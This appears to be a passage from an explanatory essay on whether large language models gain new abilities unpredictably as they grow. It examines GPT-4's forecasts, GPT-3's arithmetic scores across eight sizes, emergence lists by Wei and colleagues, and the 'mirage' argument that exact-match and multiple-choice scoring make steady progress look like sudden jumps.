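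This doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the earlier stage also includes the text, the compute and the improved methods. The check also leaves out written answers, where OpenAI thought the finished model probably had an unfair advantage because it was better at following instructions. By contrast, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of GPT-4's lead appeared after post-training.

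Leaked test questions, often suspected of inflating such results, seem to matter less. OpenAI searched the training text for matching strings of 50 characters and found a match for 25 percent of HumanEval's problems. GPT-4 scored 65.6 percent on the remaining problems, compared with 67.0 percent on the full set. However, the search would miss reworded questions.

### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results

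OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results in advance, in two exercises.

The easier one concerned loss. OpenAI trained a set of small models by the same method as GPT-4, the largest with one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and measured their loss on its own internal computer code, which it had kept out of the training text. It then fitted the curve

L(C) = a·C^b + c

where C is training compute, b is negative so that loss falls as compute grows, and c is a floor that no amount of compute removes. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, OpenAI read off the value of the curve at GPT-4's compute. The final loss landed very close to it. This is a good test of a scaling law over a very long range, but it covers only loss.

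To forecast an ability, OpenAI turned to HumanEval, where each problem asks for a short Python function and a set of tests decides whether the function works. The company let smaller models, with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, attempt each problem many times. The share of attempts that worked is the model's pass rate on that problem. OpenAI sorted the problems into groups by difficulty, and within a group it found that roughly

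−E[log(pass rate)] = α × C^(−k)

In this formula, log is the natural logarithm, E is the average over the problems in the group, and α and k are positive constants that OpenAI fitted to the smaller models. OpenAI measured C in units of GPT-4's compute, so for GPT-4 C = 1 and the right-hand side equals α. As with loss, the minus sign makes the value positive, and the value shrinks towards zero as the model improves.

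The method works because it uses the logarithm of the success rate, which shows progress in small models long before they are useful. An increase from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred is barely visible on an ordinary scale, but on a logarithmic scale it is as large as an increase from one in ten to ten in ten.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the left-hand side is 3 for a model with C = 0.001 and 1 for a model with C = 0.1. A hundredfold increase in compute has divided it by 3, so 100^k = 3 and k is about 0.24. Going from C = 0.1 to C = 1 multiplies compute by ten, which divides the value by 10^0.24, or about 1.73, so the forecast for C = 1 is 1 / 1.73 ≈ 0.58. The typical pass rate, meaning the geometric mean over the problems, is e to the power of minus each value. That gives 5 percent for the first model, 37 percent for the second and a forecast of 56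 percent for the third. A programmer who tried only the first and last models might well say that the ability to code had appeared suddenly, although a formula with two constants describes the whole rise.

OpenAI's actual task was harder than this example because its smaller models stopped at C = 0.001, so it had to extend the curve a thousandfold to reach GPT-4. The company shows the result for the third-easiest of six groups, where the forecast was very accurate. It reports that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

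The HumanEval forecasts come close to refuting the claim that nobody could have known, but only for a large part of that one coding benchmark. OpenAI says it registered them before training finished, using only information from before training began, but it published them together with the results in March 2023. Outsiders therefore can't verify the order of events or tell whether the company made other forecasts that failed. GPT-3.5 also already passed 48.1 percent of HumanEval, so writing Python was not a new ability in GPT-4.

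The most important limit is the choice of problems. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest, and it fitted the formula only to problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once, because the logarithm of a pass rate of zero is undefined. The method can therefore predict how an ability will grow if smaller models already show it occasionally. It cannot predict abilities that smaller models never show, even in a great many attempts, which are the kind the popular claim is about. OpenAI suspected that the same formula holds for all of HumanEval's problems, but it could not test this.

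### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI wrote that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict", and gave the example of a task on which larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones. Researchers call this inverse scaling. In 2022 a group of them ran a contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find such tasks. Entrants submitted a set of questions and a plot of how well GPT-3 models of different sizes answered them, according to *Inverse Scaling* (2023).

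One of the winning tasks, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose a man had a 90 percent chance of losing 100 dollars and a 10 percent chance of winning 5, took the bet, and won. The right answer is still no, because the bet loses about 90 dollars on average. The prompt begins with several solved examples in which good bets always happened to win and bad bets always happened to lose, so the examples fit both the correct rule of judging a bet by its odds and the wrong rule of judging it by its outcome. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that inverse scaling occurs when the training objective makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one, so that larger and more confident models choose it more consistently.

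OpenAI's smaller models followed the downward trend, but GPT-4 reversed it. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4 and been badly wrong. This reversal is the best evidence in OpenAI's report that new abilities can be unpredictable.

The reversal may still have been foreseeable. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), which appeared four months before GPT-4's release, tested larger models on eleven of the prize tasks and found that scores on six of them fell with size and then rose again. OpenAI compared its own result to the paper's. A careful forecaster in early 2023 would have had good reason to doubt that a falling score would keep falling, but no formula for predicting the model size at which it would start to rise. The pattern also depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added a single worked example, no task's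 score kept falling with size.

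## Tests on models that differ mainly in size

A fair test of size needs a series of models that one developer built in nearly the same way. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, comes closest to a true thousandfold test. OpenAI trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, so the largest has 1,400 times as many as the smallest. All eight learned from 300 billion tokens of the same mixture of web pages, books and Wikipedia. They share one basic design, though the larger models have more and wider layers (12 in the smallest, 96 in the largest), and OpenAI adjusted a few training settings to suit each size.

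### Eight sizes of GPT-3

OpenAI tested the models with few-shot prompts, which contain some solved examples followed by a new problem, and did not train them for the tests. Each arithmetic test had 2,000 random problems, with 50 solved examples in each prompt, and only exact answers counted as correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of the tests. TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions. In the rotated-letters test, models had to turn a string such as "lyinevitab" back into "inevitably".

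| Parameters | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | TriviaQA | Rotated letters | Reversed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 0.00 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 | 16.3 | 9.3 | 0.05 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.30 | 26.5 | 10.7 | 0.00 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 | 32.1 | 14.5 | 0.17 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 | 42.3 | 16.7 | 0.24 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 | 51.6 | 21.9 | 0.30 |
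| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 57.5 | 27.7 | 0.42 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 | 71.2 | 37.9 | 0.44 |

Scores rose most dramatically on three-digit addition. The smallest model solved 3 of the 2,000 problems, the 6.7-billion model 18, the 13-billion model 168 and the largest 1,608. A program that always answered 999, the most common sum of two such numbers, would get about two right, so the smallest model was close to guessing. With 2,000 problems, the gap between the smallest and largest models is too big to be explained by luck in the choice of problems.

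The results from the six smallest models gave little reason to expect the largest model's score. Among those six, the score rose sixfold while the number of parameters rose 54-fold. If every further doubling in size had brought the same proportional gain, the largest model would have scored about 4 percent. The 13-billion-parameter model's result would have changed the forecast, because it was nine times the score of a model half its size, but a forecaster still could not have known from it where the rise would stop.

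The tests with different numbers of digits follow a more regular pattern, in which longer sums seem to need larger models. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose sharply between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and accuracy on three-digit addition rose mostly between 13 and 175 billion. At 175 billion, GPT-3 got about a quarter of four-digit problems right and about a tenth of five-digit ones, while the smaller models got less than a tenth of either right. Anyone who had seen the two-digit results could reasonably have expected three-digit addition to improve too, even without knowing at what size.

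Brown and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the sums. They searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems, written in two common ways, and found only 17. The model's wrong answers often came from mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was trying to calculate the answers rather than recall them. Still, its arithmetic was patchy enough that saying it "learned to add" is generous. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that GPT-3 could add large numbers that may appear often in text, such as 12345678 and 87654321, but did poorly on large numbers in general. It also reports that accuracy in arithmetic is highly correlated with how often the numbers occur in text.

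The size at which a model seems to acquire addition also depends partly on the prompt. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 15.4 percent with no solved examples in the prompt, 73.0 percent with one and 55.5 percent with fifty.

TriviaQA scores show no such jump. Each larger model answered more questions correctly than the one before, and scores on the rotated-letters test rose in much the same way. Brown and colleagues describe performance on most of their tasks as scaling relatively smoothly. All eight models failed almost completely on reversed words.

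The trivia and addition tests both mark answers as simply right or wrong, so the marking alone can't explain why their curves differ. One likely reason is that trivia questions vary more in difficulty. Three-digit sums are all about equally hard, but some trivia facts appear on thousands of web pages and others on hardly any, so a slightly larger model can learn a few more of them.

The GPT-3 series supports part of the popular claim, though the claim names different models. With training text and design nearly fixed, a 1,400-fold increase in parameters turned a model that could not add three-digit numbers into one that usually could. Training compute also rose 1,400-fold. OpenAI had expected gains of this general kind. Brown and colleagues reasoned that because loss falls smoothly with size, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt might also grow strongly, and they presented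 GPT-3 as a test of that idea. But they did not forecast three-digit addition in particular.

### Abilities that appeared above a certain size

Two years later, Wei and colleagues collected cases like three-digit addition from published work. Most came from GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. For each task, they plotted the models' scores against training compute and looked for the flat-then-rising curve they call emergent. They also counted a prompting or training technique as emergent if it had no effect or did harm in smaller models but helped in larger ones.

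Tasks that improved steadily from the start did not qualify, however much better the large models were. Because the list includes only jumps, it can't show how common jumps are among all the things language models do. The label "emergent" also doesn't require a high score, since a model only has to do better than guessing. Three-digit addition and subtraction are listed as emerging at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3, where the score for addition was 8 percent.

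The threshold for the same task also differed between model families. On an arithmetic test from BIG-bench, GPT-3's scores began to rise at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA's only at 68 billion. If a fixed number of connections produced the ability, the two figures should be much closer.

MMLU, the multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, shows a similar pattern. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25 percent. In the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla families, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues found this striking because it could mean that answering knowledge questions across many subjects requires a model above some threshold. The result is also a little odd, because law, history and mathematics have little in common, and averaging scores from subjects with separate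 thresholds ought to produce a gradual rise. A skill that every subject needs, such as handling the multiple-choice format, could explain why the scores rose together, but the averages can't confirm it.

Chinchilla is the most informative of these models because it passed the MMLU threshold with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and about the same training compute. The number of parameters alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model passes, and training compute fits the results better.

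Chain-of-thought prompting is an example of an emergent technique. The prompt includes solved examples with their intermediate reasoning steps, and the model then writes out its own steps before answering. On mathematical word problems, LaMDA did better with these prompts than with ordinary ones only when it was trained with at least about 10²³ FLOP. Wei and colleagues give the corresponding model size as roughly 100 billion parameters in their text and 68 billion in their list.

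A related technique had a far lower threshold. Researchers trained LaMDA models to write down the intermediate results of eight-digit sums on a "scratchpad", and this helped models with as few as 40 million parameters, less than a three-hundredth of the size at which three-digit addition appeared in GPT-3. The LaMDA threshold is the size at which a technique starts to help, whereas the GPT-3 threshold is the size at which a score rises above chance. Still, the results show that a threshold found with one method of training and prompting need not hold for another. Wei and colleagues make the same point, and smaller models have since passed some of the thresholds on their list.

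### Word in Context

Word in Context, one of the tests on the list, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For instance, a model must say whether "bank" means the same thing in a sentence about a river and in one about a loan. There are two possible answers, so random guessing gets about 50 percent right. GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent with 32 solved examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues tried several other wordings of the prompt, and none worked well.

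Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 compared sentences poorly because of its design. It reads text in one direction, but comparing two sentences may require looking back and forth between them. That is easier for a bidirectional model, which can use the words on both sides of a gap. GPT-3 was also weak on other tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. Brown and colleagues suggested building a bidirectional model as large as GPT-3.

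This guess was sensible because BERT-Large, a bidirectional model with a small fraction of GPT-3's parameters, scored 69.6 percent after training on the task itself. That training also helped BERT-Large, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the design. Brown and colleagues offered their explanation only as a possibility.

Later results at first seemed to support Brown and colleagues. Chinchilla, which also reads in one direction and used somewhat more compute than GPT-3, did no better than chance with one solved example in the prompt. Google then trained PaLM, another one-directional model, in several sizes. The score jumped to well above chance between the versions with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. As Wei and colleagues point out, more scale was enough to achieve this, without the major change of design that Brown and colleagues had proposed.

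This is better evidence than most for the claim that nobody could have predicted new abilities. Brown and colleagues, who knew GPT-3 best, had results from eight sizes of the model, saw no sign of progress on the test, and looked to a new design for the solution. Anyone extending the flat line to PaLM's size would have been wrong too. However, one failed guess doesn't prove that no method could have worked, and Brown and colleagues never forecast that a larger GPT-3 would fail.

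This case does not support the idea that such a change takes a thousandfold increase. The largest PaLM has about three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and used about eight times as much compute. Within the PaLM family, the jump came over a ninefold increase in parameters, so a tenfold increase can be enough to produce an ability, at least when compute rises with it. The likely ratio between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is close to ninefold.

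BERT's result also shows that a small model could pass this test with a different design and some direct practice.

### Smooth overall, abrupt on single tasks

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, is about how models improve steadily in general but jump on particular tasks. Two of its three examples of abrupt change are GPT-3's arithmetic and Gopher's score on MMLU, which rose from under 30 percent in models below 6 billion parameters to 60 percent at 280 billion.

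The other example is a series of Google models that write short computer programs. When the number of parameters doubled from 68 to 138 billion, the share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 percent, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. These two models are much closer in size than the two largest GPT-3 models, so there is less room for a gradual improvement between them. But the larger model still failed seven times out of eight, and its improvement looks like a new ability only in comparison with the very small gains before it.

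The researchers compare this to the weather, where a single day is much harder to predict than the average for a season. Loss is an average over a huge variety of text, and any one task makes up a tiny part of it, so a model could go from failing at three-digit sums to solving them while its overall loss barely moved. The comparison explains how both patterns can coexist, but not why some tasks change abruptly and others don't, which the researchers say is unclear.

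They also describe how an ability can surprise people even if it developed gradually. People can type anything into a language model, so an ability may go unnoticed until somebody asks for it. As an example of a harmful ability that can develop this way as models grow, they asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, though they think nobody should use such models for this. In a separate experiment, models like GPT-3 got steadily better at making recommendations as they grew, with very little extra training data. Such an ability could improve steadily while nobody tested it, then surprise many users. Some of the astonishment at GPT-4 may have been of this kind.

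BIG-bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. Its organisers gave each task two scores. "Linearity" is high if performance improves steadily with model size, and "breakthroughness" is high if performance stays flat up to some size and then rises sharply. Tasks with high linearity tended to rely on knowledge or memorised text. Those with high breakthroughness tended to involve several steps or parts, or to use a metric that counts a nearly correct answer as a failure. GPT-3's results fit this pattern. Performance on trivia improved steadily with size, while performance on addition, which requires several correct digits and sometimes a carry, improved suddenly.

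The division makes abrupt change somewhat less mysterious because it gives forecasters an idea of where to expect it, though not at what model size. It also doesn't show how much of the suddenness comes from the metric, a question researchers later examined by scoring the same answers in other ways.

### What the size series leave open

The wider the gaps between model sizes, the less precisely a series of models can show a jump. Most neighbouring GPT-3 models differ in size by a factor of two or three, but the largest is more than 13 times the size of the next. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8 to 80 percent between those two models. If OpenAI had trained three more models in that gap, with 26, 52 and 104 billion parameters, they might have scored 25, 45 and 65 percent, a steep but steady climb. The published results are equally consistent with scores of 9, 10 and 12 percent,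 followed by a leap. The Gopher series has an even wider gap, with a fortyfold difference between its models of 7.1 and 280 billion parameters.

Models that differ in size usually differ in other ways too. In the GPT-3 series, training compute rose with the number of parameters. Wei and colleagues found that their curves had much the same shape whether they plotted scores against parameters or compute. They concluded that emergence probably depends on many related quantities, including the quality of the training text. On a BIG-bench test of questions in Persian, for example, a model needed both PaLM's training text and at least 62 billion parameters.

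"More connections" is ambiguous, since a developer can add them by widening layers or by adding layers. OpenAI did both. The GPT-3 model with 13 billion connections has 40 layers, and the one with 175 billion has 96. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with many steps, each depending on the one before, may need a network with at least about as many layers as steps. If so, a wide network with few layers could still fail at such a task with a thousand times the connections.

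Some of the tests were also too small to show a trend reliably. OpenAI compared sizes on a version of CommitmentBank with only 56 questions, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. The scores of the eight models, from smallest to largest, were 42.9, 58.9, 53.6, 69.6, 67.9, 60.7, 66.1 and 82.1 percent. The 1.3-billion model beat the 13-billion one, and the last few scores alone could look like a jump. But with 56 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by six points or more. The series also generally had only one model per size, so the results don't show how much scores would vary if a developer trained the same model again.

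All these results come from models trained between about 2020 and 2022, so the thresholds apply to the training text and methods of that time. MMLU once separated large models from small ones, but it quickly became routine, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on it.

Checking one small model many times during its training takes much less computation than training many large models of closely spaced sizes. Hong and Hong (2025) did this in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, using a network with 3.6 million parameters that learned to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. They tracked the length of the words it produced, how many were real words and how varied they were. Early in training, these measures shifted together as the model began to produce proper words instead of fragments, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual.

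The number of connections stayed the same, so added size can't have caused the shift. If the finding holds for other models, a sudden change doesn't require a huge network or an increase in size. But the finding comes from one small model and one small collection of text, so it isn't direct evidence about arithmetic or reasoning in large models. A word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so steady progress on single letters could account for some of the abruptness, although Hong and Hong regard their measures as free of arbitrary cut-offs.

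## Scoring the same answers in different ways

GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition was measured with exact-match scores, so part of it may be due to the scoring method. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) tested this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* by keeping models' answers fixed and changing only the rule for scoring them. The paper came out as a preprint six weeks after GPT-4 and later won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, according to AIhub's interview with Miranda, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024).

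"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" uses a narrower definition of emergence than the short one from Wei and colleagues. To count, a change must be both sharp and unpredictable. The paper argues that most reported cases fail that test because the scoring rule distorts steady progress and small test sets hide what weaker models can already do.

### How exact match compounds errors

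Suppose an answer has L tokens (L is a length here, not the loss) and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, meaning that a mistake in one place makes a mistake elsewhere neither more nor less likely, the chance of a fully correct answer is p multiplied by itself L times:

exact match ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match |
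|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50 to 80 percent removes three of the five errors but adds only 11 points to the score, while raising it from 80 to 99 percent removes fewer than two errors and adds about 80 points.

To bring in model size, Schaeffer and colleagues use the fact that p equals e to the power of minus the loss on a token. They assume that this loss falls as a power of the number of parameters N, as in the Kaplan scaling law:

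loss = (N/c)^(−a), so exact match ≈ e^(−L × (N/c)^(−a))

where a and c are positive constants. With invented numbers, let the loss on each answer token be 1 for some small model, and let it halve with every tenfold increase in parameters. After increases of 10, 100 and 1,000 times, the loss is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The model gets 37, 61, 78 and 88 percent of tokens right at the four sizes. Its exact-match scores on ten-token answers are 0.005, 0.7, 8 and 29 percent. Someone who tested only the smallest and largest models would see a thousandfold increase turn an apparently absent ability into a real one, although a single smooth formula produced every number.

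Taking logarithms gives −log(exact match) = L × (N/c)^(−a). OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rates on HumanEval with a formula of the same form, using compute instead of parameters.

The derivation assumes that loss falls smoothly on the answers to this task. Scaling laws describe only the average loss. A smooth fall in that average is a reason to expect smooth progress on sums, but it doesn't guarantee it.

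The other assumption is that token errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. Suppose again that p = 0.9 and an answer has ten tokens. If a model either knows the method for a sum or doesn't, it might get every token right in 90 percent of its answers and every token wrong in the rest. Exact match then equals p, so it is 90 percent instead of 35, and the metric creates no jump. If the model instead makes exactly one mistake in every answer, p is still 0.9 but exact match is zero. Compounding can therefore explain a jump only if the errors are spread over many answers.

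They also assume that every token is equally hard, which they say is empirically false, and at one step they use an approximation they admit is crude. They defend this by noting that the resulting curves look like the published ones. That is fairly weak support, since many formulas give a curve that is flat and then rises.

### Loss that improved while scores stayed flat

In 2022, Wei and colleagues had already looked for hidden progress, following a similar analysis by BIG-bench's organisers. They took six BIG-bench tasks on which the scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped. Three required the model to write an answer: arithmetic with modified rules, unscrambling words, and converting the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA) into ordinary spelling. The other three were multiple-choice. Models with up to about 27 billion parameters scored close to random guessing.

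Wei and colleagues reasoned that a falling loss on the correct answers would mean those models were improving at the tasks even though their scores were flat, while a flat loss would mean they were not improving. The loss fell on all six tasks. A small model might still give the wrong answer every time, but it gave the right answer a higher probability than an even smaller model did.

This is good evidence against the idea that nothing happens in a model until it crosses a threshold. But on the three written tasks, the loss also began to improve faster at the model size where the scores jumped, a change Wei and colleagues call an "elbow". *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei's blog post replying to critics, describes the elbow for IPA conversion as large and hard to predict. The metric can't have caused it, because the derivation of p^L starts from loss, which is the smooth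 measure.

Wei and colleagues also rescored three written tasks with every metric BIG-bench provided, including some that give partial credit, and the jump appeared each time. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good answer to part of this finding. BLEU, a common partial-credit metric for translation, counts the one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences an answer shares with a reference text, and multiplies the four results. If the reference is "hello there general" and the model writes exactly that, BLEU gives it zero because a three-word answer contains no four-word sequence. In simulations, both BLEU and a similar metric called ROUGE-L-Sum fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5 to 10 percent. A jump under these metrics is therefore poor evidence of a jump in the model, but this doesn't explain the elbow in the loss.

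### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored again

For their main test, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose sharply as model size increased. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to correct an answer. On the assumptions above, this distance is about L × (1 − p), so it changes linearly with p. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size. As predicted, each extra digit cut exact match by a roughly constant factor but added a roughly constant amount to the edit distance.

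The main weakness is that OpenAI gave outsiders access to only four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, and most of the jump in arithmetic performance falls between them. A gap that wide makes a sudden change as hard to rule out as to prove.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey*, object to edit distance as a metric. The sum 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one wrong digit, but it is off by 7,000. They conclude that the metric rewards answers that look right over answers that are close in value. This is a fair complaint about edit distance as a measure of arithmetic skill, but it matters less for detecting gradual change, because a model that gets three of four digits right has learned something that a model with none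 right has not. They also point out that the smoothed curves still have irregularities and that the match with the formula was judged only by eye, without error bounds or statistical tests.

GPT-3's published scores on three-digit addition, which cover all eight model sizes, allow a rough check. If the exact-match score is p³, where p is the success rate per digit, then the cube root of each score gives p. From the smallest model to the largest, p is 11, 17, 14, 18, 20, 21, 44 and 93 percent. The increase from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters is much gentler on this measure, about twofold instead of ninefold. Even so, p rose by only 10 points over the first 54-fold increase in size, then by 23 points over the next doubling. About half of the answers have four digits, but using the fourth root instead gives the same pattern.

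This calculation treats each digit as a separate token. GPT-3 may have packed several digits into one token, since Wei and colleagues list splitting numbers into digits as a feature that distinguished Google's later PaLM models. If a whole sum fits into one or two tokens, exact-match scoring compounds errors less, and more of the jump reflects real improvement in the model. On the available numbers, exact-match scoring explains a large part of the most famous jump but probably not all of it.

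### What a small test set hides

A test with 100 questions can't show a success rate between zero and 1 percent, because one correct answer is 1 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a limit of resolution. If a model's true success rate is 0.1 percent, the chance that it gets all 100 wrong is 0.999^100, or about 90 percent. Most testers would record a zero and might conclude that the model lacks the ability. With 10,000 questions, the same model would get about ten right and almost never score zero.

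Suppose four models of increasing size have true success rates of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, each ten times the one before. On 100 questions, the first two will very likely score 0, the third will most often score 0 or 1, and the fourth will score about 10. Plotted on a graph, these scores look like a flat line followed by a jump, even though the true success rate rises by the same factor each time.

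When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, all four GPT-3 models scored above chance, even under exact match. Their accuracy appeared to improve smoothly with size when plotted on a logarithmic scale. Berti and colleagues reply that such a scale can hide a jump, and that a rise from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent is a big change on any scale. They are right about the size of the change, but a straight line on a logarithmic scale still makes forecasting easier, because a forecaster can extend it.

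A small test set can't explain the jump in GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition, because OpenAI used 2,000 problems. Test-set size is a more serious worry for BIG-bench, where one of the six tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions.

Graphs of emergence usually show model size on a logarithmic scale, and some critics also say the jumps would disappear on a linear one. Wei redrew one of his graphs with a linear scale, and GPT-3's jump in arithmetic between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still visible.

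### Multiple-choice tasks

Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that compounding over long answers can't explain the jumps on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that multiple-choice marking has its own sharp cutoff, because the model gets credit only if it gives the correct option the highest probability.

Four models might give the correct answer to a two-option question probabilities of 0.40, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51. The first three models fail and the last passes, although the largest improvement came between the first and the second. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct one, improves steadily from 0.36 to 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24 (lower is better). Accuracy on a whole test will jump this way only if its questions are about equally hard.

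Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's BIG-bench outputs, which were public. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped as the model grew, the jump disappeared under the Brier score. The evidence is thin, because Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks and say that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, showed no jump under the original metric either.

There is also evidence of a change in the probabilities themselves. Wei and colleagues tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect options separately on their three multiple-choice tasks. The two moved together as models grew, then diverged at the size where accuracy rose. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found much the same on six BIG-bench tasks with abrupt improvement. Accuracy climbed once the model's perplexity on general text fell below 8. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss,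 so this is a loss of about 2.1. In the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters, the gap between the probabilities of correct and incorrect options began to widen at the same point.

Multiple-choice tests also have a threshold built into the marking, so the simple version of the objection based on them fails. A narrower version still holds, because the mark depends on the gap between right and wrong options, and that gap did not always grow at a steady rate. The gap also makes multiple-choice scores hard to forecast.

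### Where claimed jumps cluster

Jumps that come from the models should appear under any reasonable metric, while jumps that come from the scoring should cluster in a few. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this across BIG-bench with an "emergence score", which divides the range between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. One large jump among small changes therefore gives a high score. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any possible emergence. The number was 4 in a list that Wei had compiled by hand, and two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed cases.

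The clustering of jumps under two metrics is striking, but the 92 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench tasks use those metrics. If nearly all tasks used them, nearly all jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways, so the absence of jumps under the other metrics is informative.

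Berti and colleagues consider the cut-off, an emergence score above 100, too strict and suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also qualify. Their example is a family of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, which most people would call a jump. Its emergence score is only 8.5, so it would fail their more lenient cut-off too. The measure seems poorly suited to families with few models.

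Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that anyone who searches enough performance curves for jumps will find some that are due to chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, which they multiply by about 40 metrics and 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million, although their own figures give 88,000, which is still enough for chance jumps to appear.

In their last test, they deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they scored the networks by a new metric, the share of photographs rebuilt with an error below a fixed cut-off. For some cut-offs, larger networks appeared to acquire the ability to rebuild images suddenly. Networks that read handwritten characters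 and digits showed similar jumps when a success required several correct answers in a row.

These experiments prove that a metric can make smooth progress look like a jump, but they can't prove that this happened in any particular language model. The paper acknowledges this in its list of limitations, where it allows that language models may have emergent abilities and claims only that some reported ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer was less careful in public when he told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

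### Which score matters

Wei accepts that some jumps disappear under a different metric but doubts that this makes them unimportant. Exact match is often the measure users care about. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does little to measure whether the model can add, and any rule for partial credit would be arbitrary.

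That is true, and Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric may depend on what people want. But exact match shows when a model becomes useful, while a smoother metric helps to explain how it got there. A shopkeeper would find a calculator that is right 1 percent of the time as useless as one that is right 0.001 percent of the time, but the difference could matter a great deal to someone forecasting how the next model will perform.

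*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on Windows on Theory, compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as that height approaches a metre. A coach can therefore anticipate success by measuring the height of the jumps, but not by recording only whether the athlete clears the hurdle.

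The comparison depends on knowing what to measure. Barak doesn't think all emergent abilities are mirages, because many real tasks require a long chain of steps, where one mistake can ruin everything after it. Often nobody knows how to divide such a task into simpler parts until someone has solved it. Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss may then not be enough to predict which new tasks the model can do.

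Wei also argues that finding a smooth metric after the jump doesn't show that the jump could have been predicted. To refute unpredictability, a researcher would have to measure small models, extend the smooth metric to a larger one and convert the result into an exact-match score before seeing the real score. Wei wrote in 2023 that he had seen no substantial evidence that this could work. That may have been true for exact match and multiple choice, but OpenAI had already reported something very similar for HumanEval, where a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Wei's objection holds against the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, who rescored existing models and predicted no new ones, but it doesn't support the popular claim that prediction is impossible.

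Another of Wei's examples, Hindsight Neglect, is harder to attribute to the choice of metric. Scores on this task fell as models grew, then rose steeply with GPT-4. If larger models had been more likely to answer every question correctly, no sensible metric could have shown a falling score. The models therefore can't have improved steadily, however the answers were scored. This argument applies only to tasks where scores fell before rising, which are a small minority of the reported cases.

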